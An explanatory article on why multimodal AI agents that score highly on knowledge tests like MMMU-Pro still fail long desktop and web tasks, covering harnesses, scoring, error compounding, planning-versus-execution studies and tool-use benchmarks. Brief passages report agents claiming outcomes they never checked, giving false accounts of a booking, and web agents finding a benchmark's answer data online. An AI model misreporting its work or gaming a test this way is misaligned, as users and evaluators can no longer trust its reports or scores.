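# Why multimodal AI models that know a great deal still fail at multi-step visual and web tasks

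## How multimodal agents work and how they are scored

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text. A user can show it a medical scan, a circuit diagram or a chart and ask a question about it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It observes something, such as a web page, chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again. Agents built on multimodal models now browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for users. They fail frequently, often on office chores that require little expertise, and often even though the underlying model can answer expert questions on the same subject.

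MMMU-Pro is a widely used test of that expert knowledge. It covers 30 academic subjects, and each question includes an image relevant to the answer. In late November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* with a score of 89% at its Max setting. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the original version, MMMU, according to Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026). This is only a rough comparison, because the original was easier to answer by guessing or using shortcuts. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the leading models now have similarly high scores.

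MMMU-Pro questions are multiple choice. One sample asks what best explains the trend in an image and offers four answers, including Mongol invasions and the spread of disease along the Silk Road. The model reasons for a while, then answers A, B, C or D. Long agent tasks require more than choosing an answer, and models have scored far lower on them. The gap is closing quickly, so a figure from spring 2026 can be badly out of date by winter. An agent score therefore needs its model, date, metric and test setup listed beside it.

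### The agent loop

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe the older way of using these models as query and response, in which the model takes a fixed input and produces a single output. In an agent, the output changes the situation from which the next input comes. They write this as sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ), meaning that the next state depends on the current state and the action the model picks in it. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, the model picks each action based on the goal, the history of the interaction so far, and whatever the agent has saved in memory. A mistake at step 3 is therefore part of the history at step 4, without being marked as a mistake.

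The model can only write, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a function with stated arguments. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives a typical example, left_click with the coordinates 512 and 742, which stand for a point 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. Ordinary software reads the request, clicks the mouse on a virtual machine and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call or the software reaches its limit on the number of rounds. The software around the model is the harness, which some researchers call the scaffold. It includes the prompts, tools, memory, step limits, retries and the format in which the model receives the screen. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every observation, piece of reasoning, action and result.

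In an invented example, an employee returns from a trip abroad, photographs a hotel receipt and asks an agent to claim the money. The receipt lists a room at 180.00, a service charge of 12.00, tax of 19.20 and a total of 211.20. The company keeps its account codes on an internal web page, where 6410 stands for hotels at home and 6420 for hotels abroad. The expense form has a box for the amount, a box for the code and a Submit button. Suppose the model knows everything relevant: that a claim covers the total, that each company has its own account codes, and how web forms behave. It would get full marks in a quiz on these points but could still fail at any stage of the task.

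The agent first makes a plan. A sound plan is to read the receipt, look up the code, fill in both boxes, submit the form, and check the result. An agent with a poor plan opens the form straight away and enters a plausible guess for the code, perhaps because the form has no link to the list of codes.

Then the agent has to choose a tool. The photo is open on the screen, but the harness has scaled the screenshot down, so the printed figures are only a few pixels high. Anthropic's toolset includes a zoom function that returns one region of the screen at full resolution. Without it, the agent has to read the total from blurred figures. To use it, the agent must supply four numbers that set the corners of a rectangle, so it can pick the right tool and still get the argument wrong. If the rectangle starts a little too far to the right, the crop cuts off the start of the total and shows 11.20.

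Even with a perfect crop, the model may misread the amount as 217.20. Or it may read every digit correctly but on the wrong line, and take 180.00 as the amount. This second mistake is easy to make on real receipts. For example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, includes an expense claim with an Airbnb receipt that lists the nightly rate, a service fee and the taxes above the total.

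The crop is an intermediate artefact, something the agent makes partway through the task that later steps rely on. The note "211.20, code 6420", which the agent has to carry to the form, is another. If the note exists only in the model's running reasoning, it can disappear when the harness trims old messages to save space. If the agent noted 6410 by mistake, the claim will be wrong even if every later step is correct.

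To enter the values, the agent needs grounding, which means linking an intention, such as clicking the amount box, to the right place on the screen. If it clicks 30 pixels too low, it types the amount in the code box.

The last step is to check whether the action worked. The form may have rejected the code and shown a small red message, or the button may have only saved a draft. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes assumes the outcomes of its actions without checking them, and suggests a prompt that makes it take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. Chen and colleagues call this checking Verify and treat it as one of five functions in the loop, along with perceiving, anticipating what an action will do, planning and acting. Of the 64 benchmarks they reviewed, some of them for robots, only 3 assess Verify explicitly and only 5 assess anticipation.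 Benchmarks that don't assess Verify explicitly record a missing check only as a failed task, if at all.

Small error rates compound over such a chain. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, because one early error can spoil many later steps, and agents sometimes improve their odds by noticing a mistake and undoing it. Even so, because errors compound, a model can score very well on single questions and poorly on long tasks.

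### How agents see a screen and act on it

Agents receive the contents of a screen as an image, as text, or as both. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers computers and phones, supports all three modes. The image is a screenshot of the whole screen. The text is an accessibility tree, which the operating system or browser generates for assistive technologies such as screen readers. It has an entry for each element on the screen, such as a button, link or text box. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows part of a tree for a web shop's administration page, in which one entry is a button labelled "All Store Views", with a note that it opens a menu. The paper also tests a simpler tree that keeps the label but omits the note. The fuller tree contains more information, but its length makes it harder to train an agent on.

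For the expense form, a tree in the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool* would contain a line for a text box called "Amount" with a tag such as ref_3. The agent asks to click ref_3, and the harness finds the box. With a screenshot, the agent has to work out both the correct action and its location on the screen, according to *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare office work. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a harness that tries accessibility information before vision, similarly criticizes screenshot control for mixing together perceiving the screen, selecting a target, making the movement and verifying the result. If the agent fills in the wrong box, it is hard to tell which of these steps failed.

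The tree also has gaps. Anthropic lists embedded video, remote desktops and pages that draw their own graphics among the content that often has no useful entry. The tree's tags also go stale when the page changes. *Tactile* adds that real applications often expose trees that are incomplete, noisy or misleading. For example, the entry for the photographed receipt might contain only the word "image" and a file name, without the total.

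Whether the tree or a screenshot takes less time and fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) depends on the program and on how much of the tree the agent requests. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of desktop agents' speed, found that including the tree can add thousands of tokens at every step. In programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite, generating the tree also took much longer. Agents with the tree needed more steps in the Chrome browser and the Visual Studio Code editor, though the tree helped in some other programs. According to Anthropic's browser documentation, however, reading the tree of a typical web page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. The two findings are compatible because *OSWorld-Human* added the tree to the screenshot, whereas Anthropic advises reading the tree first and, on large pages, requesting only part of it.

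Agents can act by clicking and typing or by running code. Anthropic's browser toolset includes a function that sets the value of a form field directly and another, off by default, that runs JavaScript inside the page. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent mouse and keyboard actions as well as shell commands for inspecting files and running scripts, while the main official baselines on the same benchmark typically use only the graphical interface. A short script could fill both boxes of the expense form without any grounding. It could also bypass steps the form runs when a person types, such as converting the currency or checking that the code exists. Two agents with the same model can therefore face quite different tasks, so comparing them partly means comparing their harnesses.

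### Strict completion and partial score

Once the agent stops, a program or another model may check whether the attempt succeeded. This checker should look at the state the agent left behind, since the agent's own account can be false. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

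Suppose the checker for the expense claim has four checkpoints of equal weight. The amount is 211.20, the code is 6420, the claim has the status "submitted", and no other claim has changed. An agent that enters 180.00 and does everything else correctly gets 0.75 for the task. Benchmarks turn such task scores into two headline figures. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N, each between 0 and 1, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them like this:

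Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

The first is the partial score. The binary figure is strict completion, the share of tasks in which the agent meets every requirement. The two can come far apart, as with these invented agents:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Partial score | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
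| Agent A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Agent B is the better choice for anyone who wants claims paid. A developer might find agent A more interesting, because it completes most of every task and may need only a better final check, which a strict completion score doesn't show. But the partial score doesn't measure useful work, since a claim for the wrong amount isn't worth three quarters of a correct one. It also depends on which checkpoints the designers chose. If they had added two more that the agent meets, the same faulty claim would have scored 0.83.

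Agents' results also vary from run to run. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. For agents that have to work every time, Anthropic recommends pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the same agent, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

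### Three explanations of a failed task

If the checker marks the expense claim as a failure, the model may lack a necessary ability. For example, it may repeatedly misread the total even when given a sharp crop. Or the model may have the ability, but the harness keeps it from succeeding. Anthropic's documentation describes how this can easily happen when a harness shrinks screenshots before sending them. If the harness doesn't scale the model's click coordinates back up, clicks miss their targets even though the model pointed at the right spot.

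The test can also be wrong. The agent typed 211.2, but the checker accepted only the exact text 211.20, so a correct claim was marked as a failure. This false negative is one kind of evaluation artefact, a score or failure caused by how people built or ran the test. Artefacts can also inflate an agent's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites web agents that found the benchmark's own data online.

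Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or fail result cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that evaluators have to read the logs of what went into the agent, what it did and how the checker graded it. For the expense claim, a log would show whether the model received a legible image, where the click landed and what the checker compared. The log is weaker evidence about ability, because it can show that the model misread a number but not whether it would have read the number correctly with a better tool. Testing that requires changing one part of the setup and running the task again, as *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) does with the model, the information the agent receives and its time budget.

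A low score can have several causes at once. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the checker rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that chance variation made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The model was the same both times, so the 53-point gain came from the changes to the test and the harness, though how much each contributed cannot be determined from the two scores. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, the task is more likely to be at fault than the model, and its designers should recheck the instructions and the checker.

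The line between the model and the harness also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a token budget that cuts an agent off before it finishes. If the benchmark is meant to measure general skill, the cutoff makes the score too low. If it is meant to measure one model in one harness on one budget, the score is accurate but may not predict results in other setups. The note that vanished from the agent's history in the expense claim can be read in the same two ways.

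## Controlled tests that separate planning from execution

When an agent fails a long task, the model may have chosen the wrong steps, or it may have chosen the right steps and carried them out badly. The final score is often the same either way, so researchers test planning and execution separately. They can give the model a finished plan and count its mistakes in following it, or ask it for a plan and grade that plan without running it.

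### The arithmetic of long tasks

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the desktop benchmark with the Airbnb receipt, take an average of 318 tool calls. By the formula pⁿ, an agent that gets 99% of calls right would complete about 4% of tasks of that length. To complete half of them, an agent would need to get about 99.78% of calls right, or make one error in roughly 460 calls.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for length. If s is the success rate someone wants, the longest task an agent can complete at that rate is

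H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance with about 693 steps. On a test of single questions, the second agent would score barely higher than the first. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing fast.

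Catching errors helps as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, each step leaves an unrepaired error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). When the agent gets 99% of steps right (p = 0.99) and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 0.9), that probability is 0.001, and it completes about 73% of 318-step tasks, compared with 4% without repairs. If it repairs only half of its errors, it completes about 20%. If checking also spoils one correct step in a thousand, the completion rate at the 90% repair rate falls from 73% to about 53%.

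Real agents don't fit the formula's assumptions very well. Many calls only scroll or take a screenshot, and the agent can safely repeat them. Steps also differ in difficulty. A model that misreads a blurred total will probably misread it again, so its check is not independent of its error. Errors may also cluster in a few runs, in which case an agent with 99% accuracy per step could complete far more than 4% of its tasks.

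Ordinary benchmark results make it hard to tell whether an agent becomes less reliable as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that the risk of failure is the same for each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human takes. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than this model predicts, and Ord concluded in early 2026 that the risk declines as a task proceeds.

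*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that plotting success rates against task length cannot establish whether an agent's reliability changes during a task. In a hypothetical case, an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on easy tasks and 97% on hard ones, and half of all tasks are easy. At 100 steps, it completes 90% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. At 200 steps, it completes 82% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Doubling the length lowers overall success by only 7 percentage points, which makes the agent appear to become more reliable partway through, even though its accuracy on each type of task never changed.

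Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Using such runs from the evaluation group METR, Zhao found no evidence that risk declined for any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed against a decline, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Even under those assumptions, the reason might be that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. Zhao writes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

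### Following a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues built a text-only task that separates planning from execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and replies with the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, and the model receives "apple" in the first turn and "chair" in the second, the correct replies are 12 and then 7. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary is the knowledge, so the model only has to execute.

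The first test covered seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up or only had to add.

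Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation, or from what the researchers call self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when the conversation contains its earlier ones.

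To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, any remaining decline had to come from length. Larger models handled length better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models became less accurate as the error rate in the history rose. Making models larger therefore solved most of the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but did not solve self-conditioning.

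Self-conditioning matters most after a model's first mistake, because it makes recovery harder. It cannot explain why so few runs stayed perfect for 15 turns, since a model has no mistakes to imitate until it makes one. In the expense claim, self-conditioning would make an agent less careful after it had noted the wrong account code, when it needed extra care.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier replies were all correct or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to aim for success rather than continue the pattern of the conversation, and the models also start each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns helped the models that didn't reason, but only because the task requires nothing except the latest total.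 An agent filling in an expense form would still need details from a receipt it read earlier.

Telling models to check their own work was less successful. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, then ran out of room for text because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. The 90% repair rate assumed in the calculation above would therefore be hard to reach, at least for models of that generation.

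Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, that means about 99.81% accuracy per step for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points separates 120 steps from more than 2,000. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

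It is less clear how much of this carries over to real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's annotated records of failed runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. These estimates are rough, partly because it's often debatable which step was wrong. An agent that keeps rephrasing a bad search may be imitating its earlier mistakes, or it may be unable to produce a better query.

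*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) applied the same design to 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. The researchers prepared plans from experts' notes on the essential stages, and a typical plan had about three subgoals. An agent running on the small model GPT-5 nano then had to carry out each plan. It completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and achieved the user's goal in 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%.

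GPT-5 nano performed only slightly worse with plans it had written itself in a formal planning language. Better plans would therefore have helped it little, and most of its problems were in clicking and visiting pages. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly didn't work. When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with only 2% when it chose from a numbered list. With the list, though, it tended to pick arbitrarily when unsure.

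These agents read each page as text, so misread screenshots can't explain their failures. The models were small and cheap, and GPT-5 nano itself judged most of the results, though the authors checked a sample by hand. The study is good evidence that execution was the bottleneck for these agents, but a stronger model might have little trouble clicking and fail mostly at planning.

### The 2025 dispute over long puzzles

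Apple researchers had earlier suggested, more pessimistically, that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. They based this on long, simple tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is present. On each puzzle, the models did well up to a certain size and then failed almost every time. Giving them the solution algorithm for Hanoi did not help.

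Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to flaws in the test. At ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for more than 12 or 13 disks doesn't fit into an output of 64,000 tokens. River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, yet the checker counted it as a failure when models didn't solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, raised the same objection to the unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked models to write a short program that prints the moves, rather than list the moves themselves, several solved the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, though in too few trials for firm statistics.

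The point about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits explain much less of the failure. Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, well below the limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short to save space. But the revised paper reports illegal or wrong moves early on, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, which stopping early would not explain. Most models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

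So the finding that these models made mistakes while following a procedure they were given still stands, but the inference that they could not reason is much weaker. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) repeated the Hanoi test with randomly labelled disks, to rule out memorized solutions, and found the same collapse. The results fit a model in which small random errors accumulate. Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain this way, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

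If small slips cause the collapse, correcting each one before the next move should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests this on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi and reports completing just over a million moves without an error. For each move, the system makes separate model calls until one answer leads by a set number of votes, discarding replies that look unreliable. Without this correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake.

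Running code is another remedy. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models still collapsed on deep circuit problems when working without tools, but were much steadier when they could run programs. Both remedies work well on puzzles because a program can store and pass on the exact position. An agent using a website often has to read its position from the screen. If it misreads the screen, voting on the next click may only produce agreement on the wrong one.

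*LEAD* (2026) gives a model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for a game with sliding checkers, and requires it to write down each move and the resulting position. This tests for cases where the model chooses the right move but records the wrong position. The equivalent in an expense form would be clicking the correct box and then misremembering what it contains.

### Grading plans without running them

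Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, take the opposite approach by grading plans without running them, so a broken website or a missed click can't affect the score. The benchmark has 4,209 cases across 22 domains, with text, images and video. The team started from existing benchmarks and real user traffic, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to lengthen many of the tasks and add tools. Two authors reviewed every case in the main set of long plans.

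In 1,109 cases, the model must write the entire plan before any tool runs, naming each tool, its arguments and the reason for using it. In another 900, it sees a partly completed task, including the tool outputs so far, and must supply the next one to three actions. The remaining cases test whether the model can ignore 2 to 10 irrelevant tools (1,500 cases), replace a broken tool (300), and refuse a task that cannot be done (400). An AI judge decides whether each plan would work and satisfy every requirement. It compares the plan with a reference solution, but should also accept a different plan that would work.

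The table gives results for 6 of the 12 models. The third column of figures shows the change in percentage points, and the other figures are percentages.

| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Change in whole plans with irrelevant tools | Replaces broken tool | Refuses when visual evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | −22.0 | 76.3 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | −7.3 | 78.0 | 16 |
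| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | −12.3 | 76.7 | 53 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8 | 60.2 | −1.0 | 77.7 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | −5.3 | 42.3 | 64 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 38.8 | −3.1 | 37.7 | 50 |

All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on next actions, and the difference was very large for the weaker ones. GPT-4o chose acceptable next actions in 57.6% of cases but wrote a correct whole plan in only 19.5%. Whole plans were also harder in a comparison on 300 matched cases. Every model's accuracy also fell steadily as the number of actions to predict rose from one to three.

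Many of the faulty plans were close to correct. The judge also graded each plan from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o's plans averaged 0.62 even though fewer than a fifth of them were fully right. For 11 of the 12 models, the most common fault in whole plans was breaking an explicit instruction or constraint, which GPT-5 did in 16.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 43.7%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which more often left out part of the task. Misunderstanding the user's goal was rare, at 0.3% for GPT-5 and 1.7% for GPT-4o. A model that knows a subject well can still fail because its plan omits a condition the user stated.

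On the subset used for this test, adding useless tools that resembled the right ones cut the share of whole plans that GPT-5, the best planner, got correct from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its next-action score fell by only 6.7 points. When a model writes the whole plan at once, it has more chances to pick a wrong tool, and it never sees a useless result that might make it change course. The weaker models' scores dropped only slightly, but this is little evidence that they handle irrelevant tools well, because most of their plans were already wrong.

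Replacing a broken tool seems to be a separate skill from writing a whole plan. When one tool returned an error and another could do the same job, Qwen3VL-235B switched to the substitute about as often as the best models did, although it was poor at writing whole plans. GPT-4o more often tried something else, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the failed call in 24.3% of cases. A developer choosing a model for an unreliable system might therefore prefer one that ranks low on the main planning score.

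Among the unsolvable tasks, the models handled open contradictions fairly well, refusing 60% to 80% of the time. They did much worse when a task depended on information that nobody had supplied. GPT-5 refused 40% of those tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%. The leading models differed most when images or video were missing, with GPT-5 refusing 89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. In the expense claim, a model like Gemini 3 Pro would often plan to enter a total from a receipt it could not see.

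Revision helped a great deal when models produced whole plans. With critiques based on the benchmark's list of common errors, InternVL3.5-241B rose from 22% correct to 60% on a test subset. The benefit was smaller when models chose only the next action, and models that reviewed their own choices often got worse. Qwen3VL-235B fell from 78.0% to 67.3% when it reviewed its choices without the list. As in the earlier recovery arithmetic, when most first choices are right, a reviewer that changes too many of them can spoil more steps than it fixes.

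These scores depend on an AI judge, and a plan that looks workable may still fail on a real system. For example, the judge can't detect that a website requires a login nobody mentioned. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the leading models can plan at the end of 2026.

### From separate abilities to whole tasks

Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results. They used 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, and 200 from τ²-bench, in which the agent and a simulated user can both act on the environment. Each of three models worked without a written plan, then with its own plan, and then with the same plan after one round of revision. Gemini 3 Pro, told not to reveal the answer, critiqued the plan, and the tested model revised it. The ToolSandbox scores below measure, in percent, how closely the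 agent's steps matched the expected ones. The τ²-bench scores are average rewards between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Share of plans correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
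| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Revised plans produced better results than the first plans in all six comparisons. Both ran with the same model and settings, so the gain must come from the revision or from chance. The gain doesn't measure planning ability alone, though, because a strong outside model had pointed out the faults.

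The gains in results were also much smaller than the gains in the plans. On τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans almost doubled, from 43.0% to 83.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Poor execution may partly explain the gap. An agent can also recover from a faulty plan once it sees what the tools return, in which case fixing the plan beforehand adds less. And because the critiques and the grades used the same list of errors, the grades may overstate how much the plans improved.

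An agent also may not do what its plan says. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines agents that declare one way of working and then depart from it, because nothing in a typical harness holds them to the plan. When this happens, a good plan score is little evidence of how the run went. Departing from a plan can also improve the result. After one round of replanning on live websites, Aghzal and colleagues' agents wrote plans less like the human ones but completed substantially more of their subgoals, presumably because they had by then seen how the sites worked.

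For the same reason, multiplying separate planning and execution scores doesn't reliably give the success rate on whole tasks. Suppose a model writes correct plans for 75% of a set of tasks and can carry out a supplied correct plan for 75% of them. Multiplying gives 56%. If the model has trouble with planning and execution on the same tasks, it could succeed on 75% of the set. If it never has trouble with both on the same task, it will succeed on only 50%, assuming it can't recover from a bad plan along the way.

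A supplied-plan test can still show developers what to work on. If an agent fails even with a good plan, improving execution will probably help more than improving planning. That result applies only to the model, harness and tasks tested, and text-only tests leave out the step from seeing to planning. *DualWorldBench* (2026), a set of delivery-planning tasks from Nanjing University, examines that step with separate questions on perception, understanding a scene's layout and planning. It gives agents maps as text, images or both. Agents that perceived a scene and understood its layout correctly did not necessarily produce a delivery plan that met all the constraints.

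## Benchmarks that check each use of a visual tool

Many visual tasks require an agent to change an image before reading it, for example by cropping a receipt, rotating a scanned page or sharpening a distant sign. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so they don't show whether these steps went well.

An agent can get the right answer after using its tools badly, or without using them at all. *Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks with image tools and web search, includes a question about which arm a distant person in a blue hat is raising. An agent that crops the wrong person has about an even chance of answering correctly. In another task, the agent estimates how many small tiles cover a bathroom wall, rounds the number to one significant figure and works out the cost of laying them. The reference solution rounds to 7,000, but any estimate from 6,500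 to 7,499 leads to the same price. The rounding also hides an error in the reference solution, which gives 71 × 99 as 7,075 instead of 7,029.

A wrong answer is hard to interpret too. One photo in the benchmark shows a petrol station's price board and, in the background, a real estate firm's "For Sale" sign. The agent has to read the firm's name (Aronov), find the year it was founded (1952), look up the average US petrol price for that year ($0.27) and subtract it from the price on the board ($2.89), which gives 2.62. An agent that gives another number may have misread the sign, looked up the wrong firm, found the price for the wrong year or misread the board.

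Tool-use errors fall into four groups, which the hotel receipt with a total of 211.20 can illustrate:

- The agent doesn't call a tool it needs. It guesses the total from the blurred screenshot.
- The agent calls the tool with wrong arguments. It asks for a rectangle that starts too far to the right.
- The intermediate artefact is faulty. The crop shows 11.20.
- The artefact is correct, but the agent misreads it. The crop shows 211.20, and the agent enters 217.20.

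Wrong arguments often lead to a faulty artefact, as they do here, but either can occur without the other. A malformed call may return only an error message, and a sensible call can produce a useless image if an earlier step damaged the original. These failures need different remedies. Better instructions might make an agent zoom in more often, but they won't help it read a sharp crop.

### Checkpoints for images and searches

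Agentic-MME, released in April 2026, has 418 tasks with more than 2,000 checkpoints. Agents get 13 image operations, such as cropping, rotating and adjusting contrast. They also get four web tools for searching text, searching by image, reading pages and downloading pictures. About half the tasks are Level 1, which need a single image operation. Level 2 tasks need a short sequence, often with a web search. The Level 3 tasks, of which there are about 81, typically require the agent to go back and forth between the image and the web, or combine clues from several places.

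In one Level 3 task, the agent has to find the shop sign to the right of Dior's, identify the brand, and give the 2025 minimum wage of the state that joined the United States in the year the brand was founded. The sign is partly blocked, so only fragments such as "KS" and "HERS" are visible. The agent has to guess that the brand is Brooks Brothers, search for it, and compare its golden fleece logo with the photo. Brooks Brothers was founded in 1818, the year Illinois became a state, so the answer is Illinois's 2025 minimum wage, $15.00.

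These tasks are still short. Human reference solutions average 1.2 tool calls at Level 1 and 4.1 at Level 3, while an average task in OSWorld 2.0 takes 318 calls.

The annotators wrote the tasks by working backwards from a model's mistakes. They asked a strong model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe an image and looked for details it missed or invented. They then processed the image until the same model could identify the detail, and wrote a question about it. For each step of the solution, they recorded its purpose, the operation, the correct processed image and a question to answer from that image. For searches, they recorded keywords, web pages and the expected finding. Finally, they gave a strong model the correct intermediate results and kept the task only if the model then reached the right answer.

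Wei and colleagues score the steps on two axes. The V-axis covers visual evidence and has two parts. V_tool is the share of visual checkpoints at which the agent starts the required kind of image operation at the right step. V_true is the share at which a processed image contains the evidence. A judge model sees each processed image and answers the annotator's question, such as what road name appears in the crop. The checkpoint passes if the judge gives the expected answer for any of the agent's images.

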